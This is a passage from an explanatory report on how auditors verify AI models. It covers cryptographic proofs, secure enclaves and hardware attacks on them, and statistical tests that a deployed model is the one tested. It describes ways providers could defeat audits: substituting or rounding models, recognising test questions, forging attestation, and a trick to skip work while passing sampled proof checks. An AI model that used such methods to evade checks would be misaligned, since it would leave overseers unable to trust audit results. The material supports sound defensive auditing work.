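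For example, suppose a provider has committed to network A, which should turn 700 into 1,400, but secretly runs network B and returns 1,405. If the provider reports the true activations, the first check gives 2·700 = 1,400, which doesn't match the returned answer. The provider could pass that check by reporting the first activation as 702.5, because 2·702.5 = 1,405, but the customer can detect this by checking that activation, which should be ReLU(700) = 700. The customer checks only one of the four middle units on each path, so one path has a 25% chance of finding the false value. Eleven paths find it with probability 1 − 0.75^11, or about 96%.

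A customer's checks would rarely catch a false value in just one of a layer's thousands of units, so the method depends on false values being widespread. Anchuri and colleagues argue that a provider running a substantially different model would produce widespread false values, and their experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B supported this. They also tried several ways of forging the activations, and the checks caught all of them. They conjecture that a cleverer forger would also fail, but they have not proved it.

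The method takes milliseconds where zkLLM takes minutes, but it reveals some of the provider's weights and activations. Anchuri and colleagues recommend it for audits with many repeated queries, and for providers that face a penalty if caught cheating.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, combines sampling with secret weights. Instead of using the integer surrogate, the provider runs its ordinary floating-point model and records the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation. For every sampled block, the prover works out the precise result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within a permitted distance of it. In the earlier example, where the precise sum was 1,008, a permitted distance of 10 would let 1,000 and 1,010 pass but not 1,100. Each check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from block to block.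 In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honestly computed results failed.

The provider also commits to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing tokens, so the proof can cover a system prompt or reasoning that the customer never sees.

If a fraction s of the calculation is false and the prover has to open k random blocks, the probability of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − s)^k

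With s = 0.5, checking one block catches cheating half the time, checking 10 catches it 99.9% of the time, and checking 20 misses it about once in a million attempts. Song requires many more than 20 because a hash of the provider's own data determines which blocks are checked, so a dishonest provider can make a trivial change to the data and try again with a new selection. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and aims to keep the total chance of success below 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, so each attempt must succeed with probability at most 2^−104. Each extra block halves that probability when s is 0.5, so about 104 blocks are enough. Song uses 105 in each of three groups, or 315 in all.

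Song's default guarantee covers only cheats that affect at least half of the calculation or half of the generated tokens, so it does not cover a provider that skips 49% of the work in every answer. The samples would almost certainly catch a cheat that large anyway, since 0.51^105 is also tiny, but they can miss much smaller ones. If the provider changes one token in an answer of 500, which could turn "approve" into "deny", then s = 0.002, and 105 samples miss the change 81% of the time. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% takes 2,073 samples and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and the guarantee still does not cover a change to a single word.

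Most ways of saving money affect far more than one token. If the provider sends a request to a cheaper model, every block is false, and Song found that secretly rounding the weights makes at least 68% of the calculation false. But Song also describes a trick in which the provider blanks out most of the work of reading the prompt in a way that looks consistent from one block to the next. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of that work while making only 4% of the calculation count as false. With s = 0.04, about one attempt in 73 would pass a check of 105 samples, so a provider that kept trying would soon succeed. Song considers such tricks exotic and leaves them outside the guarantee, and has not measured how much this one would harm the answers.

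FlashProve-Next still takes a lot of chip time. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450.2 seconds with 153 samples. That many samples is enough only if an outside source supplies the random choices and the provider has fewer chances to retry. Song has also not finished proving that this version keeps the weights secret. For now, Sable can prove the whole of a much larger open model in less time.

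If the customer already has the weights, the provider may not need to produce a proof. In *Maverick*, the customer's computer holds part of the model, sends the large multiplications to the server and checks the results as they arrive. The server does no extra work, but the method doesn't work for a model whose weights are secret.

### Proofs about training

Proofs of training are much further from practical use. ZKAudit could prove every training step for a film recommender with about a million weights, for thousands of dollars. zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, extends proofs of training to language models. So far, such work has mostly covered fine-tuning, often a form called LoRA, in which the developer trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Such proofs can support a claim like "we adapted this public model using only these records", but not one about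 how a leading developer trained its model from the start.

Training Mistral's Large 4 took about two months on 4,000 chips. If proving each step took 72 times as much computation as running it, as with FlashProve, the same chips would need 12 years to prove the whole run. Rounding is another obstacle. A language model's answer ends after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, but each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Small differences between whole-number and floating-point arithmetic can therefore add up to a different model. To prove the origin of the model it sells, the developer would have to do the actual training in whole numbers.

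Sampling reduces the number of steps that need proofs, but it works badly for the claims people most want to check. An auditor who demanded proofs for 300 random training steps would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had broken the rules in 1% of all steps. But a developer could train on a set of test questions in a single step. If the run had 500,000 steps, a sample of 300 would have a 0.06% chance of including that step.

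Governments may care more about how much training takes place than about the data. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a possible agreement between countries to slow AI development, under which developers would need to give each other credible evidence that they were keeping to the limits. It notes that several groups are extending proofs to the computing used in training. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help too, by letting a regulator confirm that a provider's chips are busy answering requests. But Song points out that such a proof shows only that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, not which chip carried it out. A provider could produce the record on some of its chips while the rest trained a new model.

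## Running the test on secure hardware

Proving that a language model produced a given answer still takes far more computing than producing the answer. An auditor can avoid most of that extra computing by controlling where the model runs instead of demanding a proof afterwards. The usual tool is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can report which code it is running. Engineers also call it a secure enclave, and cloud companies rent it out as "confidential computing". Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip with the feature.

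### A test between two parties who distrust each other

Suppose the developer of model M won't hand over its weights, and the auditor won't hand over the 299 test requests, because the developer could prepare for them. They could proceed like this:

1. They agree on a program that runs M on the requests, and on what the program may release.
2. One of them starts the program in an enclave, usually on a rented machine.
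3. The hardware measures the program and signs a report that identifies it, and each side checks the report.
4. The developer sends its weights and the auditor sends its requests, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program runs the test and releases the agreed output, with a signed statement of which weights, requests and code produced it. The enclave then shuts down and its keys disappear.

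While the test runs, the processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, so an administrator who looks there should see only scrambled data.

The agreed output limits how much information either side can secretly extract. The number of harmful answers among 299 has only 300 possible values, so it carries about 8 bits, while the weights of even a small language model take up billions of bits. If the program is allowed to release activations or free text, the developer has to read the auditor's code much more carefully.

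Developers may also keep the code that runs their models secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as addition and multiplication, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

### Remote attestation, step by step

The signed report is called remote attestation. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

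1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in the report.
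4. The auditor sends a random number, which also goes into the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. The chip signs the report.
6. The auditor checks the signature, the random number and every hash. If they are all correct, the auditor encrypts the audit set with the enclave's public key and sends it.

The last check works only if the auditor knows which hashes to expect. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, which let anyone turn the public source code into the same file, bit for bit. A single honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a switched program.

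The two sides still have to trust several people and things:

- **The chip maker.** If its certification keys leak, anyone who has them can forge reports. It also supplies low-level firmware that outsiders cannot inspect, although every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to target one of them.
- **Whoever has the machine.** This has turned out to be the weakest point.
- **The code in the enclave.** Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the operating system allowed remote log-ins, an administrator could change the test after the auditor had checked the report.
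- **Whoever checks the report**, if the auditor leaves that to a service.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a complete system of this kind on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclave records each result in a public log, with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic prompts, using 500 prompts for each. Nitro had little memory and could not use a graphics chip, so they rounded the weights to 4 bits and ran the model on ordinary processor cores.

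| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit model in the enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| 4-bit model, no enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 4-bit model, no enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| 16-bit model on a graphics chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' figures, running the model in the enclave cost 48 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. They give the overall ratio as 21.7, but that is for the four cores without an enclave. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine and leaving half the cores out of the test. Nearly all the rest of the cost difference comes from not using a graphics chip. A 500-token answer took about four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. The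 researchers expected a version on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

With 500 questions, chance could explain the differences between the 4-bit model's three scores. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher than the one in the enclave, partly because of the rounding and partly because the 16-bit model could read longer texts. The system can certify that one model is a rounded copy of another, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the copy's results could then stand in for the original's. But a 7.5-point gap is a good reason to test the model that customers will use.

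### The OpenMined trials

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, has run two trials on H100 chips. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the first, run in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

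The trial did not protect any real secrets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges. Google DeepMind piloted evaluations that involved real secrets in 2026, and Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the results on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Only the evaluators could read the prompts and the answers.

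Trask and colleagues did not publish scores. They also did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model, but they cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5%. They report three shortcomings. Google could not rewrite all of its software with open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that no outsider had inspected. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get the same hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

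Google also owned the model and ran the data centre, so the evaluators were hiding their prompts from the company that physically controlled the machine. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read them. The arrangement protects well against prompts slipping into training data by accident, but much less well against a developer determined to cheat. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because neither side owned the machine.

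Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Mistral's two-terabyte Large 4 would need at least 25 such chips, with encrypted connections between them. According to OpenMined's 2024 account, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as their next step.

### Supervised rooms

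Both trials tested only inputs and outputs, but an enclave can also run an auditor's probes or gradient searches and release only the results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call this kind of access "de facto white-box" because the evaluator can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. They recommend combining technical safeguards, such as enclaves, with confidentiality agreements and physical security.

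The physical version needs no special chips. The auditor works in a guarded room at the developer's offices, on an air-gapped machine (one not connected to any network). Staff check what the auditor brings in and takes out. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation the best format, but in 2025 they described it as not yet feasible. It has since happened on a small scale, in the six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in.

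A guarded room protects the weights well, but it gives the auditor no signed evidence of which model the machine is running. A developer that keeps the machine afterwards may also keep a record of the audit set. The auditor could instead bring the computer, and the two sides could destroy its drives together at the end. That would suit a single important test better than a monthly check.

### Attacks on the hardware

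The main objection to enclaves is that researchers keep breaking them. Some attacks require physical access to the server, while others require only control of its software.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Physical access and a $50 device | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access, a device costing under $1,000 and control of the operating system | Attestation for Intel SGX and TDX and for Nvidia's chips; secret keys inside AMD SEV-SNP |
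| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the server's software | Memory protection and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the server's start-up software and of its hypervisor, which runs customers' virtual machines | The same |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server and a device costing under $200 | Protected machines on Intel and AMD, and attestation for Intel TDX |

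*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for AI audits because it shows that attestation can be forged. The researchers extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false reports that looked genuine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no protection. A dishonest developer with the same ability could read the audit set, run a different model and sign any score it liked. Earlier work had put the equipment cost at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes.

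TEE.fail showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat its enclave alone. A year later, in November 2026, Trask and colleagues still wrote that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to do this. Their pilot used Intel TDX, which the attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) also breaks. *DDRop* says that its device can be installed in minutes and runs at the memory's normal speed, so it would be harder to notice than earlier devices.

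The software attacks weaken the argument that a locked data centre is enough. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that reads and changes protected memory on AMD servers without physical access, and Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack that also forges attestation reports.

Attestation has a further weakness even when nobody has broken the chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used way of connecting to enclaves. The attestation report shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. A user can check a genuine machine's report and still end up sending data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven methods of tying the report to the connection,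 and none prevented this misdirection. The affected products included Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp.

### Replies and fixes

The chip makers reply that they never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such attacks remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot repair the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Intel (2025) says that it offers an optional mode on newer processors that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates against a different physical attack, even though AMD considers that attack out of scope too.

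AMD does treat software attacks as its responsibility. The Hacker News reports that AMD issued firmware against Mior and an update against a data-leaking attack called Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. Server makers were due to receive further fixes in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. The server's owner still has to install these updates. An attestation report includes firmware versions, so an auditor can refuse a machine that is out of date.

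The chip makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly worries about hackers and other customers and is willing to trust the company that runs the data centre. That reasoning does not apply to an audit if the developer runs the data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that users of enclaves have started to check where a machine is, and that some accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. Intel also advises users to find out who has physical control of the machine. For an audit, the simplest precaution is to use a data centre that belongs to neither side and have its owner confirm which processor ran the test.

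Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makes of hardware. A developer would then have to break all of them to forge a consistent result. But the weights and the audit set would be on every machine, so an attacker could steal them by breaking only one.

### Secure hardware or cryptographic proof

| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Under 5% extra on an H100, by Nvidia's figure | 72 to 94 times ordinary use for FlashProve |
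| Model tested | The ordinary model, if it fits | Usually an integer surrogate |
| Audit set hidden from the developer | Yes, unless someone breaks the enclave | No, because the developer runs the model |
| What could make a false result pass | A broken chip, a leaked key or flawed code | Broken cryptography or a flawed checking program |
| Maturity | On sale, with a first test of a secret model in 2026 | Working prototypes |

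The difference in speed matters less for an audit than for a service with millions of customers. At Sable's price for 4,096 tokens, proofs for all 299 of M's answers would cost about $19. But Sable doesn't keep the weights secret, and FlashProve normally covers only one token. For a long test of a secret model, an enclave is currently more practical. It also lets the auditor reuse the questions, because the developer never sees them.

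A proof is better evidence when the developer has the machine and a strong reason to cheat, because owning the hardware doesn't make a false proof easier to produce. Failures are also easier to fix with proofs. If someone finds an error in the checking program, auditors can correct it and recheck the old proofs, whereas if an attestation key leaks, nobody can tell from the signatures alone which old reports were genuine.

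In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" (two to three years) and "requires R&D" (five to ten years) to "speculative". Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. The readiness ratings cover only whether the technology exists, not whether it withstands cheating. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

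The paper is dated 10 September 2026, before FlashProve and Sable came out. By Ansari's definitions, proofs for large language models now count as near-term, since working systems exist but still need to require less computation and cover more of each answer. The conclusion about states also needs qualifying, because a state with its own data centre could use an attack like TEE.fail to forge attestation but could not feasibly forge a sound proof that a committed model produced a particular answer. It could still run other models elsewhere and offer no proofs about them.

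## Checking that the model in use is the one that was tested

A proof or an enclave can show that a particular model passed a test. But a hospital that later buys access gets whatever the provider runs under that model's name, and the test result applies only if this is the same model with the same settings. Suppose a provider claims that model M gives harmful answers to at most 1% of requests, and an auditor finds a rate of 0.5%. If the provider then sends one request in five to a cheaper model with a rate of 5%, customers get harmful answers to 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4% of requests, which is above the claimed limit even though the audit was correct.

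### How the two come apart

When the model in use differs from the one that was tested, most of the causes are ordinary business decisions. Developers release new versions, which can lose abilities the old ones had. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a test on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public list of changes. Providers also round the weights to fewer bits, rewrite the system prompt, add or remove filters and tools, and limit how long a model may reason before it answers. When their servers are busy, they may route some requests to a smaller model.

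Other causes are accidents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a weeks-long bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. It also reports that some companies' hosted copies of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61–72% similar to a reference copy, on rough measures of how the model used tools.

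A developer can also enter a specially tuned version in the test itself.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights. Meta said in its launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Willison in *llama 4*, that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. This public leaderboard scores models by visitors' votes on which of two models gave the better answer. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the experimental version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

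People could not download that version. Meta had tuned it for conversation and entered it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests. The Decoder's *metas llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers in these contests were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It also changed its rules and added the public version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd, according to a post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

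Meta had some defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But readers could not tell from this that the score, though a real measurement, was for a different model from the one they could download. LMArena could measure the difference within days because anyone could run the released version.

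### With outputs only

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this on several open models. The models could often name their family and developer, but they correctly reported their size or how their weights had been rounded less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt told non-Llama models that they were Llama, the family names they gave became much less reliable.

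A better method is to compare many answers from the service with many from a reference copy, which statisticians call a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for language models. It measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do:

T = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2·S(reference, service)

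Here S is the average similarity of two answers. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two texts have the same token. *AgentProv* (2026), a test for AI agents, uses a simpler measure. The auditor repeatedly asks the model to choose between tools that do the same job, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same tool and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the reference copy chooses tools A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 times out of 100, and the service chooses them 40, 40 and 20 times. Two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. For two service answers the probability is 0.36, and for one of each it is 0.38. So

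T = 0.46 + 0.36 − 2·0.38 = 0.06

Here T is the sum of the squared differences between the frequencies, 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06. To find out whether 0.06 is large, the auditor splits all 200 answers at random into two groups of 100, recalculates T, and repeats this many times. The random splits give an average T of about 0.012, and only about 1% of them reach 0.06. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the service differs from the reference.

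A provider can hide a substitute model by using it for only some requests. If one request in five goes to the model that chooses 40, 40 and 20, each difference in frequency shrinks to a fifth and T shrinks to a twenty-fifth, or 0.0024. That is well below what chance alone produces, and the auditor would need about 25 times as many answers to get equally strong evidence.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each from both sources. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several rounded and watermarked versions of five models. They then tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. Together AI passed every test. Liang, who co-wrote the paper, is one of the company's founders,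 although the paper says that no provider heard about the research before publication.

Cai and colleagues got worse results from the same kind of test. On smaller models, it detected rounding to 8 bits less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, it did no better than chance when the provider used the rounded model for only 20% of answers. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version, but these distinguished original from rounded models with only about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

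Benchmarks were little better at detecting a substituted model. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.2% on the general knowledge test MMLU and a copy with rounded weights scored 77.8%, while the copy did better on a set of graduate-level science questions. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

A substitute this hard to distinguish from the original may be good enough for many customers, but it could still make a safety claim false. Suppose rounding doubles M's rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 1% and changes nothing else. Even the best possible classifier, shown one answer at a time, could then identify the version correctly only 50.25% of the time.

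### With a copy of the weights

An auditor who has the weights can check individual answers, but regenerating each answer and comparing the texts doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token. None of the answers exactly matched those from their local copy of the model, presumably because small rounding differences had changed at least one token in each.

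Two methods from 2025 avoid this problem. The auditor feeds the service's finished answer through the reference copy and checks each token against the text that came before it. The copy can process the whole answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing it.

The first method, from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), has the provider send a fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. For every 32 tokens, the provider packs the last layer's 128 largest activations into 258 bytes. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs them least. Computers store each activation with an exponent, much as scientists write 3.2 × 10^5, and the auditor counts how many of the 128 exponents differ from the reference copy's. In tests on different chips and software, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatches, below the limit of 38. Using a different model produced at least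 125, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67.

People already use this method. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a language model partly on strangers' computers and used TOPLOC to check their work. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Contributors were rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work, and they did not know which results would be checked.

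Ong and colleagues warn that TOPLOC may reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation only when both sides use the same hardware and software, and that it has difficulty detecting slight fine-tuning. The fingerprint also shows only that someone ran the claimed model over the text, so a provider could have a cheaper model write the answer and then run the claimed model over it once to make the fingerprint.

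Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, also checks how the service chose each token. A common way to choose one at random is to add a random number to every token's score and take the highest total. The random numbers all follow from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can work out which token should have won. The auditor then calculates

d = (highest total) − (total of the token the service returned)

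Suppose the reference copy's totals are 5.5 for "no", 5.3 for "yes" and 2.1 for "maybe". If the service returned "no", d is 0. If it returned "yes", d is 0.2, which rounding might explain. If it returned "maybe", d is 3.4, which is much harder to explain. The auditor caps extreme values of d, then averages d over many tokens.

With an honest provider, over 98% of tokens match exactly. DiFR detects rounding of the weights to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes typically take 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A variant that compares compressed activations needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit rounding, but, like TOPLOC, it can't check how the service chose its tokens.

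To use DiFR above temperature zero, the auditor needs the provider to accept a seed and explain how it draws tokens. At temperature zero there is nothing random to reproduce, so anyone can already use DiFR to check a company that hosts an open model. But a dishonest company could run the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

### When an honest provider changes the settings

These tests can also wrongly flag honest providers. In the tool example, a new system prompt alone could change the choices from 60, 30 and 10 to 40, 40 and 20. The test would show a difference even though the weights were the same.

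*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in services that sell coding agents. A provider may legitimately change the system prompt, switch reasoning on or off, or use an official 8-bit copy of the model. The researchers ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine such configurations and audited it with six existing methods. Every method wrongly flagged the honest service in at least one configuration. Three of them, including Gao and colleagues' test, flagged it every time reasoning was off.

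Collecting more evidence makes false accusations more common, because a larger sample makes a harmless difference easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues compared open models' coding behaviour with a single reference configuration, the rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four.

Allowing a larger difference before raising the alarm does not help either. On a standardised scale, three permitted changes shifted the agent's behaviour by 4.6 to 13.5 units. Three altered copies of the model, including one modified to stop it refusing requests, shifted it by only 1.7 to 3.1 units, so a limit loose enough to accept all the permitted changes would also accept all three copies.

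CertClaim makes the permitted changes part of the claim:

1. The claim names the model and lists every configuration in which the provider may run it. Lu and colleagues compiled lists of six to nine from public documents.
2. The auditor runs coding tasks on the genuine model in each configuration and records how it works, such as how many calls it makes and when it edits or tests code.
3. The auditor gives the service fresh tasks of the same kind, along with separate probe questions.
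4. The auditor rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence.

Suppose the list contains two configurations. A p-value is the probability of getting evidence at least this unusual if the service is the claimed model in that configuration. Two kinds of evidence give two chances of a false alarm, so the auditor doubles the smaller p-value.

| Permitted configuration | p-value from coding tasks | p-value from probe questions | Twice the smaller |
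|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reasoning off | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both results in the last column are below 0.05, so the auditor rejects the claim. If the auditor had judged each kind of evidence separately, the provider would have passed, because the coding tasks fit the first configuration and the probe questions fit the second.

Lu and colleagues prove that this procedure wrongly flags an honest provider at most 5% of the time, however large the audit. This guarantee requires that the provider stay in one listed configuration throughout and that the auditor's reference data come from the genuine model.

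CertClaim was tested on three open and five closed models in 18 settings, with 44 models in all. The table compares it with four of the older methods. LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to a few specially written questions, and KBF uses wrong answers that a model tends to repeat. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

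| Method | Settings with acceptable false accusations | AUC | Substitutes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 1 of 18 | 0.734 | 11.1% |
| LLMmap | 11 of 18 | 0.726 | 32.2% |
| KBF | 12 of 18 | 0.762 | 63.6% |
| *AgentProv* | 0 of 18 | 0.747 | 0% |
| CertClaim | 18 of 18 | 0.992 | 97.0% |

"Acceptable" means that the measured rate was statistically compatible with 5%, so it could be somewhat higher. The comparison also puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because most of them assume that the customer controls the prompt and settings. Lu and colleagues therefore gave them the list of permitted configurations too. This mostly fixed the false accusations, but each method then missed some substitutes. For example, Gao and colleagues' test did worse than guessing on the hardest substitute for Qwen3.5-27B. That substitute was the copy that no longer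 refused requests, which an auditor checking a safety claim would particularly want to catch.

CertClaim often missed models made by blending the claimed weights with a small share of a closely related model's. One batch of tasks caught a provider sending a quarter of its traffic to a substitute model between 70.8% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. When a provider recognised half of one set of probe questions and answered those with the real model, detection of a 4-bit copy fell to 15%. Providers could also learn to recognise invented coding tasks, but they could hardly distinguish audit tasks from ordinary work when both came from the same real software projects.

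A longer list of permitted configurations protects more of the honest providers but gives a substitute model more chances to resemble an entry. CertClaim checks only that the model is genuine, not that it behaves equally well in every permitted configuration. If the auditor measured M's harmful answers with reasoning on, the result may not hold with reasoning off. For a safety claim, the list should therefore contain only configurations the auditor has tested.

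### When only the developer has the weights

Outsiders cannot use TOPLOC or DiFR on a closed model. Their only reference is the developer's own service, which is enough to check a reseller. Lu and colleagues' method takes its reference data for closed models from that service, and in their tests it distinguished all five closed models from substitutes almost perfectly. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes another test for resellers, which also estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute.

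Neither method can detect whether a developer has replaced the model behind its own service, because the reference changes too. A reseller that passes requests on faithfully will still match the new reference.

Gao and colleagues' test can also compare a service with its own past, so an auditor can save answers from the tested model and use them as the reference later. On the day of the audit, the auditor would ask the audited system and the public service the same secret questions, using an ordinary customer account for the public service. A difference would suggest that the developer had supplied a special version, as Meta did to LMArena. Repeating the questions every month could reveal later changes. A difference would not show whether the change was harmful, and the test could miss a small or occasional substitution.

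The auditor needs the developer's help to get stronger evidence. The developer could commit to the tested weights and prove that sampled answers came from them, or run the service on hardware that supports remote attestation. It could also let the auditor run DiFR on the developer's premises, using the tested weights and a random sample of the answers given to customers.

For some claims, the auditor can test the public service again instead of establishing which model it runs. Repeating M's 299-request test with fresh requests sent through ordinary accounts would check the current rate of harmful answers from whichever model is in use. This works only while the provider doesn't recognise the requests as a test, and it can't replace tests that need access to the weights, such as fine-tuning.

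## Who does the checking, with what access and under which laws

An auditor can send questions to a public service without permission, but needs the developer's consent to switch off the service's filters, examine the model's weights or obtain a proof. At the end of 2026, developers in the United States still mostly decide whether to give that consent. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028, and six leading companies have promised the White House to hire one sooner.

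### Who tests the leading models

Non-profit groups, commercial firms and government institutes all test frontier models, the most capable AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, an evaluation organisation, much the same access as its own employees have. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with several more. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders who have seen this information can publish their conclusions instead.

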